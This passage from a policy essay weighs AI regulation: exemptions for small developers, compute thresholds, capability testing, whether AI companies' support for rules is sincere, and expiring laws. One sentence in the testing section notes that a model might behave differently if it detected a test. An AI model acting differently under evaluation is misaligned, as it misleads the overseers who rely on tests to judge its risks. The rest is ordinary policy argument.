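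The simplest reply is to exempt small companies. If the hypothetical rule applied only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, no company would pay more than 2% of its revenue to comply. Amodei's outline covers frontier companies and frontier models, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to reduce the burden on smaller developers. Sacks's objection would then apply mainly if the law defined a frontier model so loosely that it covered small models adapted for one business.

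For a newcomer at the frontier, the cost of training a model is a much higher barrier than the cost of complying with the rule. If training a leading model costs $1 billion, a $10 million compliance cost adds only 1%. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues made much the same point about barriers. This argument is weaker if a company finds a far cheaper way to train, because compliance would then be a larger share of its costs.

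A company just below a revenue threshold might avoid growing past it or split in two. Lawmakers could instead make the duties rise gradually with revenue, but every additional category gives companies another definition to lobby over.

Public funding would address the cost of audits. Suppose auditing the largest and the smallest company in the table costs $10 million each. A levy of 0.2% of revenue would raise $20 million from the large company and $40,000 from the small one, enough to pay for both audits. The government could then choose the auditors, which would remove the conflict of interest in the September accord, under which companies hire their own. The legislature would have to protect the levy, because companies might try to cut the audit budget if they could not repeal the audits.

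The hardest problem for any exemption is that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry especially about models that people can download and customise, since customising them can leave few safeguards in place. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability also keeps falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. An ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest of these rates, or in about seven months at the fastest.

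A fixed threshold based on computing power can therefore cover firms that are no longer at the frontier, as Ball warns, because more companies become able to afford large training runs. It can also miss dangerous models, as those trained with less computing power become capable enough to do serious harm. Raising the threshold would exempt more of those firms but also more of the dangerous models.

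Testing models for dangerous abilities would handle both problems better than relying on size alone. A public body could give every new base model (one that others adapt) a short, free test, and impose expensive duties only if the model could help with something like a biological weapon. A small company with a harmless model would pay almost nothing. The scheme would need a capable testing agency and a reliable test, and a model might behave differently if it detected the test. The companies would also try to influence which abilities counted as dangerous.

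If a small company builds a dangerous model, its size is a poor reason to exempt it from the rule. The rule would then be a barrier to entry, as safety tests for medicines are, and the public might reasonably accept less competition in exchange for safety. The objection is strongest when a rule that costs companies less to comply with would protect the public equally well.

### Is the plea sincere?

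A company's motives are hard to observe, but its proposals and conduct give some evidence of them. Voluntary restraint suggests that a company wants more than to burden its competitors, because otherwise it would wait until the law required restraint. Anthropic has let in embedded evaluators, begun to try the 14-day waiting period and delayed a large training run by six weeks. These steps put some burden on Anthropic, though Lifland's estimates suggest that the delay hardly slowed the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

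The terms Amodei chose are stronger evidence. A company seeking to protect itself would probably ask for federal preemption and immunity from lawsuits if it complied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him rejecting both. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he says obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. OpenAI, by contrast, asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state laws.

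Amodei thinks Anthropic can pull other companies towards better practices, and do so more forcefully when it is ahead, but he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that the company is therefore racing towards superintelligence while asking for a slower race. In 2024 Anthropic sought and obtained changes that weakened California's SB 1047.

Employees' views are separate evidence on whether profit explains the calls for restrictions. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the pace of frontier AI. VandeHei and Allen report that many staff at the two companies think the strongest unreleased models are too dangerous to release. Employees may gain from a law that keeps competitors out, especially if they own shares, but some want to stop training new models entirely, which is difficult to explain as a way to make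 money.

Companies could do more to show that their support for regulation is sincere. A developer could publish its position on every AI bill and the amendments it requested, which lobbying disclosures do not reveal. It could also support rules that hurt it more than its competitors. The clearest test would come if Anthropic lost its lead. If it still supported limits when they protected a competitor's lead, that support would be hard to dismiss as self-interest.

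Even a company that sincerely feared its own models might propose an audit that only a large firm could pass, because it would naturally design the audit around the way it works. Legislators therefore need to examine what a newcomer would have to do and whether it could meet the same standard more cheaply.

### The case for waiting

Even a rule that treated every company fairly could be a mistake if legislators wrote it before they understood the technology. Winter and Bullock accept that acting too early may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules. Lawfare warns that current legal definitions of AI may not fit future models. This has already happened with thresholds based on training. Ball describes how they missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from a later stage of training.

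Companies that have already paid to comply with bad rules may also want to keep them, and auditors may lobby to keep a test they are paid to run even after it stops finding problems. Waiting to regulate avoids this entrenchment, and it would be the better choice if the harm from AI were reversible and legislators could be sure of acting later. Callander doubts that they could, and Barnett doubts that the harm would be reversible.

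One answer is to put the basic duty in the law and let an agency adjust the details. Winter and Bullock want definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Amodei would similarly let an agency lengthen the waiting period. But companies would then lobby the agency, out of public view, for a looser definition. A law could limit this by setting a minimum that only the legislature may lower and requiring the agency to publish its evidence for any other change.

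Another answer is a rule that expires unless the legislature renews it. Expiry forces legislators to reconsider the rule, but it also makes the rule easier to end, because opponents only have to stop a majority from renewing it instead of winning a majority to repeal it. In the earlier illustration, a legislature that lost a fifth of its original power each year would have a 40% chance of passing a renewal after three years, and no chance if a race doubled the speed of that loss.

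Expiry dates therefore suit some parts of a law better than others. Duties to report accidents and admit inspectors need little technical knowledge to write and could be permanent. Numerical thresholds go out of date quickly and need a fixed review date. If the old threshold stayed in force until the agency published a new one, companies could not end the rule by delaying the review. They might still delay it if progress had made the old threshold too lax, so the law would also need to let a court order the agency to complete the review.
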